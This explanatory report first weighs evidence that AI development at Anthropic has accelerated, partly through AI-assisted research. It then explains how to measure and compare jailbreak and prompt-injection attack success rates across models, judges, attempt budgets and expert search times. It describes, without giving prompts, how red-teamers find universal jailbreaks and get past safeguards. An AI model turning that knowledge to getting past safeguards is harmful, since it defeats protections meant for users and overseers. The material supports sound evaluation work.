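The AECI combines many benchmarks, so a single faulty test is unlikely to explain a change this large. But the benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to messier tasks. If capability on gradable tasks now rises twice as fast as before, while capability on messy tasks rises at the old rate, an index of gradable tasks will show a ratio of 2, whereas an index that weights both kinds equally would show 1.5.

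METR also sees a reason to think the index understates progress. In its report summary, METR mentions evidence that growth in the AECI has sometimes lagged behind growth in real-world impact (the summary is reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Impact could grow faster than the index because a small improvement in reliability can make a model useful for work it could not do before.

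Revenue measures real-world impact without relying on benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The combined rate can rise even if no company's growth speeds up, because Anthropic has been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold, so Anthropic makes up a growing share of the total. If one company grows 10-fold and the other 3.5-fold, total revenue grows about 4-fold when the faster company has a tenth of it and almost 7-fold when it has half. The revenue figures therefore give little support to the claim that Anthropic's models have started to improve faster, but they don't refute it, since revenue also depends on prices, sales and competition.

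Anthropic's staff can also see the internal benchmarks in the AECI and decide what to train for. If they concentrated more on the skills those benchmarks measure after October 2025, the index would rise faster than general capability. One could measure this effect by comparing the slope on the internal benchmarks with the slope on outside benchmarks that nobody at Anthropic had worked towards.

### One jump or a steeper line

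For part of 2026, a single model accounted for most of the apparent acceleration. Anthropic had fitted a line to eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the question of whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

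Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old line. This is weak evidence about how fast Anthropic's best models were improving, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and so did not set a record.

A jump of 5.8 points would not be enough to produce a ratio of 1.9. Suppose the index kept rising by 13.6 points a year after October 2025, apart from one such jump halfway through the next twelve months. The index would gain 19.4 points that year, 1.4 times the old rate. A separate line fitted to evenly spaced results from that year would be steeper than that, at about 1.6 times the old slope, because a jump in the middle tilts the line. A ratio of 1.6 is within METR's interval but below its central estimate.

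METR also had data on several later models that was not available to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models by code name. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. thezvi accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

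This is good evidence against a single jump, because the new results come from well after Mythos Preview. However, including unreleased models can create an error if the chart dates older models by their release and newer ones by the end of their training. Suppose Anthropic always releases a model three months after training ends, and its models improve at a constant rate. If the chart switches from release dates to training dates during the year after October 2025, twelve months of progress will appear to have taken nine, and the slope ratio will be 1.33. Dating every model by the end of its training would avoid this.

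METR also learned of an unreleased model from 2022. It can't affect a baseline that begins in March 2024, but it could change a longer one. If it was better than the public models of its time, including it would raise the start of the old trend and make that trend less steep, so the recent acceleration would look larger. A strong unreleased model from just before October 2025 would make the old trend steeper, so the acceleration would look smaller.

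### Anthropic and the other developers

METR's ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high. If Anthropic's index now rises by 26.6 points a year, an old rate of 14 points gives a ratio of 1.9, and an old rate of 19 gives 1.4. An error of about a third in the old rate would therefore explain the whole difference. The second explanation could mean that 1.4 is too low. If other developers tuned their models heavily to benchmarks before October 2025, their scores would have risen faster than their real capability, and the later speed-up would look smaller than it was.

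The public ECI also shows less acceleration than the AECI. Epoch AI estimates that the best public score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, based on data that include records from 2026. If that rate had doubled in October 2025, the best score would have gained an extra 14 points within a year, and a single line at the old rate would no longer fit. Epoch AI did find a speed-up in the public index, but it came earlier, in 2024.

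Anthropic may have been catching up to the frontier, which would reconcile the two indices. A company that starts behind the frontier can improve faster than the frontier does without changing the ECI's frontier trend. Suppose Anthropic was 8 points behind in October 2025 and drew level a year later, while the frontier advanced by 14 points. Anthropic would have gained 22 points, almost 1.6 times the frontier's rate. That would be a real acceleration at Anthropic, but catching up could not sustain it once the company was in front. METR says its estimate may be too high, partly because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

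Unreleased models are another possible reason. The public ECI can't include models that nobody outside the company can test, so an acceleration in the latest internal models would not appear there until they are released. The two indices also use different benchmarks. The public index is therefore strong evidence against a doubling of the rate across all released models, but only weak evidence against a doubling inside Anthropic.

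### Training compute

METR says it is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute is not the cause of the faster progress. That would be an obvious explanation, because companies usually get better models by using more computing power to train them.

If training compute triples every year, it may add the same number of points to the index every year. Compute would then contribute to progress but not to its acceleration. It could explain a higher slope only if it began to grow faster, or if each tripling began to add more points.

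If compute did not speed up, everything else must have sped up by more than the overall ratio. Suppose half of an old rate of 14 points a year came from compute and half from better algorithms, data and research. If the compute half stays at 7 and the total rises to 26.6, the other half has to rise to 19.6, which is 2.8 times its old rate. METR considered a large acceleration surprising for a similar reason. Progress depends partly on compute, and research tends to have diminishing returns, so other inputs would have to grow very fast.

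METR saw internal data on compute in several areas of training. Outsiders can't repeat its calculation, but the role of training compute is a less subjective question than how much AI helps researchers, so METR's confidence deserves considerable weight. But ruling out training compute still leaves several explanations besides AI, including more staff, better training data, more compute for experiments and good ideas that people had without AI's help.

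### How much comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. The date of the change in slope is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it.

If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it added 0.72 to the old rate, and the ratio without AI would have been about 1.2. By this count, AI alone would have doubled the rate only if the overall ratio were at least 2.25, which is above METR's central estimate but well inside its interval.

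Some of the evidence comes from informal polls and interviews with Anthropic's staff. Those using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR says the interviews and surveys suggest AI use is roughly doubling the pace of progress, but they are hard to interpret.

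A 12-fold gain in productivity and a 2-fold gain in progress are compatible if staff are not the only constraint. Suppose people's work takes up 55% of the time in a research project, and waiting for experiments takes up the rest. The project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / productivity gain)

A 6-fold gain in productivity makes the project about 1.8 times as fast, and a 12-fold gain makes it 2.0 times as fast. Even unlimited productivity would make it only 2.2 times as fast. So the doubling in self-reported productivity could have made little difference to the speed of research.

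People may also misjudge their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged the report's staff survey to be weak evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In February, Anthropic used the survey to argue that risk was low, whereas the newer polls point towards a large speed-up, but the same doubts apply to both.

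Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. On one natural reading, the claim means that AI benefits Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely. People may instead have been thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most, or counting work they would not have bothered to do without it.

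The amount of code that staff produce doesn't depend on their impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' total output. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and finds the same result in every economic model he considers. He notes that others at METR disagree.

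A simple model shows how much the assumption about code quality matters. If research output depends on code with a weight w, and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^w. With a weight of one third, output doubles. But if AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same work, useful code increases only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. An eightfold increase in merged lines is therefore less decisive than it sounds. Progress also doesn't speed up in proportion to research output if the easiest improvements come first.

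Together, these sources make it likely that AI is substantially speeding up Anthropic's research, but they don't support a figure as precise as 80%. The polls and code counts could share a bias, because tools that produce a lot of visible work may make people feel more productive than they are.

METR also looked for limits that might end the acceleration and saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in capabilities over the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. AI mostly assists people at Anthropic rather than making major contributions on its own, though METR saw signs that this may soon change.

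### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose this and to describe the redactions that mattered for its conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

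Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

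His argument is reasonable for details about training methods but weaker for numbers that describe only the result, such as how the estimated ratio changes with different groups of models. Publishing those numbers would help competitors little and would let outsiders check the claim that selection doesn't explain the acceleration.

There is some reason to trust METR's reading of what it saw. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence apparently changed their minds. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also criticised Anthropic's public August report, saying it "overall understates" the acceleration. But neither point makes up for the missing data, so someone outside both organisations should treat the estimate as the opinion of well-informed experts and allow for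 more uncertainty than METR does. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including its position relative to the RSP. Both analyses would draw on the same internal data, so agreement between them would not be independent confirmation.

### Fixed and moving baselines

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a threshold for automated AI research that is based on the speed of progress and that all the main companies could use. The evaluator measures AI progress, determines a baseline trend, and checks whether a new model breaks that trend. They prefer this to estimating expected harm because faster AI research could worsen many risks rather than lead to one particular kind of damage.

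The baseline can stay fixed or move forward with time. Suppose the yearly gain on an index grows by 30% every year and the threshold is a slope ratio of 2.

| Year | Points gained | Ratio to year 0 | Ratio to the previous year | Ratio to the average of the previous two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 13.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | – |
| 2 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
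| 4 | 28.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Progress crosses the threshold in year 3 with the fixed baseline but never does with either moving baseline, even though the rate has almost quadrupled by year 5. A moving baseline detects sudden changes but can miss steady acceleration. It can also reset an alarm when progress hasn't slowed. If the rate doubles once and stays there, its ratio to the previous year's rate returns to 1 a year later.

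A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the period. On the public ECI, a future rate of 20 points a year would be 2.4 times the rate before April 2024 (8.3 points) but only 1.3 times the rate after it (15.5 points). METR's reference period starts in March 2024, so it lies almost entirely after that change. If Anthropic's progress also sped up in early 2024, METR's factor of 2 comes on top of that earlier acceleration, and a baseline from before 2024 would give a higher ratio. But a baseline from a period when the company's progress was unusually slow, for reasons that no longer apply, would make an ordinary recovery look like a dramatic acceleration.

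A fixed baseline also gets harder to measure against over time, because old models become unavailable, benchmarks saturate, and each revision of the index can change the old slope. An evaluator could freeze the reference period and its list of models, and recalculate both the reference slope and the current slope whenever the index changes. They could then publish the ratio of the current slope to the reference slope, along with its ratio to the previous year's slope. The first ratio would show how much faster progress has become since the reference period, and the second would show whether it is still speeding up.

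## Attack success rates and when they can be compared

Red-team results have no equivalent of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many models on one scale. Testers usually publish an attack success rate (ASR), but each tester decides what to attack, how often to try and what counts as a success. One report can therefore give a model an ASR of about 10% while another gives its successor about 40%, even if the successor is twice as hard to break.

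### What goes into an ASR

Despite the name, an ASR usually measures the share of goals that the attacker achieves, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, and not the share of attacks that succeed. It depends on five choices:

- the goals, usually a list of harmful requests
- the attack procedure, including what the attacker knows about the model
- the number of attempts allowed for each goal
- the judge
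- the rule for summarising all the attempts in one number.

The way testers summarise the same attempts can triple the reported attack success rate (ASR). Suppose they try each of three attacks once on each of ten requests. The first attack works on two requests, the second on three others and the third on one more. Six of the 30 attempts succeed, so the average rate is 20%. The best single attack has a rate of 30%, and at least one attack works on 60% of the requests. Researchers have published all three figures as ASRs and have used the label "Top-1" for both of the higher ones.

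The attack procedure can matter even more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of prompt injections that arrived directly through chat and an average of 3.77% of those that arrived through tools and outside content, a rate about 75 times as high. A chart that used the chat figure for one model and the tool figure for the next would show a large drop in security even if the two models were equally secure.

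### Two conditions for a valid comparison

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of ASRs is meaningful when it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two ASRs to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, requires each ASR to accurately estimate the quantity it stands for.

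Their main example of incoherence is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported an ASR of 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for an established competitor. Huang and colleagues took one response to each request for the competitor, but took eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, for their own method and judged only the most promising one. A request that succeeds on only 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The two percentages can't show which method is better.

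Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone raises the ASR. A large study by Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR of 31% for unaltered requests to an older Llama model, with one response each, and 88% for the best of 17 methods, with about 50 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the unaltered requests 50 times, the ASR was 83%. Their judge and settings differed from the earlier study's, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best method works better than repetition. But extra attempts could account for most of that method's apparent advantage over unaltered requests.

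The same study also shows how measurement validity can fail. It reported ASRs above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in this category and found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered only the other nine would have an ASR of 90% without clearly violating the policy.

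Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness. If a model complies with 60% of the requests about adult content and 30% of those about crime, the crime requests may simply have been harder to get past its defences. The comparison would be sound if both sets were representative samples of what real users ask, because the two rates would then show how often the model complies with each kind of request in practice.

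### How the number of attempts changes the result

If every attempt on a goal has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

ASR over k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an older model yields on 1% of attempts and a newer one on 0.5%.

| Attempts per goal | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% |
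| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

If one team tests the older model with 10 attempts and another tests the newer model with 100, the published attack success rate (ASR) rises from 9.6% to 39.4%. When both models are tested with the same number of attempts, the newer model always has the lower ASR, but the gap depends on that number. The newer model's ASR is half the older model's with one attempt and almost the same with 1,000.

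One can try to undo the effect of the budget by solving the formula for p:

p = 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/k)

Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), which summarises an update to the International AI Safety Report, gives a success rate of about 50% for prompt injection when attackers get ten attempts. If every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, this implies a success rate of 6.7% per attempt and 99.9% with 100 attempts. But the published figure would also fit a case where attacks always succeed for half the goals and never for the other half, and then 100 attempts would still achieve only 50%.

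In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran 384 attacks 50 times each against a system based on GPT-4o. Many attacks had success rates near zero, while a smaller group succeeded much more often. They point out that two sets of attacks with the same average success rate on one try can have different success rates when the attacker gets several tries.

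The formula overestimates Anthropic's prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. From their one-attempt rates of 0.5% and 0.2%, it predicts 7.2% and 3.0% over 15 attempts, but Anthropic measured 5.5% and 2.0%. Rounding in the one-attempt rates is too small to explain the gaps. The formula always overestimates the success rate when p differs between goals and the attempts on each goal are independent, but it can underestimate the rate if the attacker learns from failed attempts.

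Testers can avoid the conversion by recording every attempt and publishing the ASR at several budgets. Readers can then compare two studies at any budget they share, if the other choices also match.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Let s be the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. With one output per goal, the expected result is

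measured ASR = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of outputs are harmful, the measured rate is 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%. If 1% are harmful, the measured rate is 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%. The true rate has halved, but the measured rate has fallen by only about an eighth. At the lower rate, about 85% of the flagged outputs are harmless.

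The judge's errors also make the improvement harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 2% to 1%, a tester would need about 2,300 outputs per model with a perfect judge and about 12,800 with this one.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (measured ASR − f) / (s − f)

For the first model this gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%, which matches its true rate. But the correction requires good estimates of s and f, which testers get by having people label a sample of outputs. If f is estimated from 500 harmless outputs, its standard error is about 1 point. That alone gives the second model's corrected rate a standard error of about 1.1 points, larger than its true rate of 1%. The measured ASR can also fall below the estimate of f by chance, which makes the corrected rate negative. If the judge is hardly better than chance, s − f is close to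 zero, and small errors in the measurements produce large errors in the corrected rate.

If f is the same for both models, most of the error in estimating it cancels when the tester compares them. But judges often make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a type of safe response from Claude 2.1 that two judges often mistook for harmful, a mistake that was rare on other models. They also give an invented example in which two systems each produce harmful outputs 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones on the first system, while on the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Testers therefore need the judge's rates for both kinds of error on each model, not just its overall accuracy.

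False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a model gives only harmless answers, a judge with f = 5% and independent errors will flag at least one of ten attempts 40% of the time, so the measured ten-attempt ASR would be 40%. Correcting that figure with the single-output error rates would give an estimated true rate of about 41%, although the actual rate is zero. The tester should correct the single-attempt rates instead, or measure the judge's error rates on whole groups of ten attempts.

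### Eight judges on the same outputs

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). Only five of the papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the judge to decide what counted as harmful.

The researchers then applied eight judges from this literature to the same 2,080 responses, which came from trying 520 requests with each of two attacks on two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 responses from the weaker attack by hand.

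On that attack, the ASR for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. All eight judges marked 918 of the 1,040 responses as failures and 10 as successes, and they disagreed on the other 112. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 successes the human had found. When ASRs are low, judges can agree on most responses and still disagree on most of the successful attacks.

The cutoff for success also changed the result. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. For a judge that used a scale from 0 to 10, the ASR ranged only from 5.6% to 6.2% across cutoffs, because most of its scores were at the two ends of the scale.

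Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The last row of the table applies the correction formula to OpenAI Moderation, using error rates calculated from Wan and colleagues' counts and averaged over both models.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation, corrected with average error rates | −4.8% | 14.0% |

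After correction for multiple comparisons, only OpenAI Moderation showed a statistically significant gap between the models. The other six judges put the models within a point of each other, and the human labels showed no significant difference. OpenAI Moderation's gap came mostly from false alarms. It flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human did not count as successes. Another judge, which looks for refusal phrases, identified 32 of those as refusals, and most of them were replies to requests about weapons.

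The corrected figures are worse than the uncorrected ones because the judge flagged about 7% of Llama 3's harmless responses as harmful, but only 2% of Llama 2's.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. One judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while another requires an output that could plausibly do damage. The human labels reflect one person's criterion, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. The study used only two old models, and the amount of disagreement may differ on current ones.

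All eight judges did agree that the second attack was far stronger, with a lead of 58 to 91 points over the first, depending on the judge and the model. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it can easily produce a gap of a few points. Wan and colleagues recommend checking comparisons with more than one judge.

### A series over time

Testers can measure whether safeguards are improving by running the same attacks on old and new models. OpenAI did this with its own cyber jailbreak tests for *Path to Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. If every response that isn't a refusal counts as a success, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%.

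Both models took the same tests, so the gain doesn't come from easier requests. It would still overstate the improvement against new attacks if developers had trained Astra on attacks like the ones in the set. Such training is normal and useful. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced reported jailbreaks, added mitigations and tested them again. But training on known attacks lowers the ASR on a fixed set faster than the ASR on new attacks.

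Suppose a fixed set of attacks and a fresh set both start with a 40% success rate. Each new model is 10% more resistant to attacks in general, and its developer also blocks half of the attacks in the fixed set that would still have worked.

| Model | ASR on the fixed set | ASR on equally strong fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 18% | 36% |
| Third | 8% | 32% |
| Fourth | 4% | 29% |

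After three updates, the ASR has fallen by about nine-tenths on the fixed set and by about a quarter on fresh attacks. The fixed set still shows that old attacks no longer work, which matters because many attackers reuse published ones.

Test results are easier to interpret when readers know whether developers built the test before or after training the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was revised to clarify which of its alignment evaluations OpenAI built after training. The same information would help readers interpret red-team results, since an attack set built after training can't have been in the training data, though it may still resemble attacks that were.

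Fresh attacks have a different problem, because attackers improve too. Testers can separate the two effects by running new attacks on the old model as well. Suppose they get these results:

| Attacks | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's fixed set | 40% | 10% |
| This year's adaptive attacks | 70% | 45% |

The older model's ASR rises from 40% against its own year's attacks to 70% against this year's. The model hasn't changed, so the attacks have become stronger. Against this year's attacks, the newer model's ASR is 45%, about a third lower than the older model's. If each model faced only the attacks of its own year, the ASR would rise from 40% to 45% and the safeguards would seem to have got worse. On the fixed set alone, the ASR would appear to have fallen by three-quarters.

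For adaptive attacks, this comparison is fair only if the attackers put the same effort into each model. Attacks developed against the newer model and reused on the older one might miss the older model's particular weaknesses. Total effort can also change a lot between releases. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and tested its safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release. A longer search tends to find more jailbreaks even if the safeguards are no weaker, so raw counts of jailbreaks found don't show a trend in safeguard strength.

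### Pooling several studies

Adding up attempts from different studies can reverse the result. Suppose one study uses strong attacks and another uses weak ones, and each tests both models:

| Study | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | 40 of 100 (40%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Weak attacks | 45 of 900 (5%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| Total | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) | 273 of 1,000 (27.3%) |

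The newer model has a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the older model in both studies, but its ASR for the two studies combined is more than three times as high because it was tested on far more of the strong attacks. An analyst should therefore calculate the difference between the models within each study, then combine the differences.

Studies often express each difference as an odds ratio, the odds of a successful attack on the newer model divided by the odds on the older one. Suppose four studies find odds ratios of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2, and the logarithm of each has a standard error of 0.2. The average on the logarithmic scale corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.62. If the studies all measured the same underlying ratio, the 95% interval would run from 0.51 to 0.75, which would be strong evidence of improvement.

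But these ratios vary much more than sampling error can explain. A random-effects analysis allows the true ratio to differ between studies:

observed log ratio = average + difference for that study + sampling error

The variance of the four logarithms is about 0.36, and sampling error accounts for only 0.04 of it. The remaining 0.32 comes from real differences between the studies, such as the attacks or the judges. The 95% interval for the average then runs from about 0.34 to 1.11, so it includes no improvement at all. With only four studies, even this interval is probably too narrow. (Partial pooling applies the same idea.)

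Pooling studies can't remove an error they share. Wan and colleagues found that many papers reuse the same requests and judges, so four papers may provide evidence closer to that of one or two independent ones. Studies with different attempt budgets also don't belong in the same average unless the analyst can recover their results at a common budget.

### Expert time and cost

The UK AI Security Institute's experts broke every system they tested, so the institute also compares how long it took them. They needed 10 minutes for one leading system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. The UK government's press release called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

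The ratio is very uncertain. If each time comes from a single search, and the chance of success per minute is constant within each search, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The two searches also involved different work. In the first, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, and the 10 minutes don't include the time somebody else had spent discovering it. In the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. Publishing a jailbreak can cut the expert time from hours to minutes even though the safeguards haven't changed.

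The choice of harm matters almost as much as the choice of system. Both searches targeted biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports search times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, a 30-fold difference.

Later results use other harms and other measures.

| System | Requests | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
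|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the institute's two systems | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the institute's two systems | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before release | Cyber | Hours, in some cases |
| Grok 4.5 | Five risk areas | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Five risk areas | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Five risk areas | More than $14,200 (none found) |

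The 6-hour figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder, which reports that the institute's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. Penligent, a security company's blog, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, and that OpenAI mitigated the specific ones it received. The 7-hour and 6-hour figures concern different harms, so the drop doesn't show that safeguards weakened. But the later results show that experts could still break new OpenAI models within a working day, at least before the final fixes.

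The dollar figures come from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a non-profit that researches AI security. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, so its results compare the models much better than two separate searches would. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. Even with equal budgets, the size of the gap between models depends on the attacker. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Gemini 3.1 Pro (63 against 18), while expert-guided attacks found 1.7 times as many (385 against 231).

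FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the institute's experts had found several for GPT-5.6 before its release. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference. FAR.AI also built its attacks from publicly documented techniques, while the institute's experts could invent new ones. A high cost on the leaderboard is therefore good evidence of protection against attackers who combine known methods, but weaker evidence of protection against skilled attackers with time to experiment.

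To measure a trend in expert time, testers would need several experts to attack each system separately, with the same requests, public information and definition of success. They should also count the experts who gave up, since leaving them out would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. With ten completed searches per system instead of one, the interval around a 42-fold difference would narrow from 1.1–1,600 to about 17–103.

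## What it means when testers find no failures

When every tester gives up without finding a failure, this is called a null result. It shows that these testers found nothing with the methods and time they had, but failures may still exist.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which outsiders tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by prototype filters, to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demo to the public for a week, and The Decoder (2025) reported that participants defeated the system within days.

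The two results could both occur even if the filters were equally strong both times. If 1% of people with similar skills could break the system, the chance that all 183 would fail is 0.99¹⁸³, or about 16%. A group of 1,000 such people would almost certainly include at least one who succeeds.

### The rule of three

Suppose each of n independent trials has a probability p of producing a harmful output. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound on p, the evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

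(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is nearly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 cases and advise surgeons to remember it when they read of a zero complication rate.

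*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one request in 174. For Anthropic's 183 participants, the upper bound on the share of similar people who could break the system is 1.6%.

The bound covers only harm the judge can detect, on requests like those in the test. If the judge detects half of the harmful outputs, the bound for 520 clean trials doubles to about 1.15%. Kaur also compared the wording of AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be close to what attackers send.

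An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate itself. If the evaluator starts by treating all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the average estimate after 520 trials without a failure is 0.19%. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral starting point, gives 0.10%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can lead to conflicting advice, and that a cautious upper bound may backfire when someone uses it in later calculations. It recommends using all the available information about the rate instead.

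*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper bounds can overstate the risk, because their pessimism compounds. Suppose a model passes 520 clean trials in each of ten harm categories. The ten upper bounds average 0.57%. But pooling all 5,200 trials gives an upper bound of about 0.058% on the model's average harm rate, a tenth as high.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

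To measure the strength of a clean result, Kaur compares how probable it is under two hypotheses, one with a higher harm rate and one with a lower rate:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]^n

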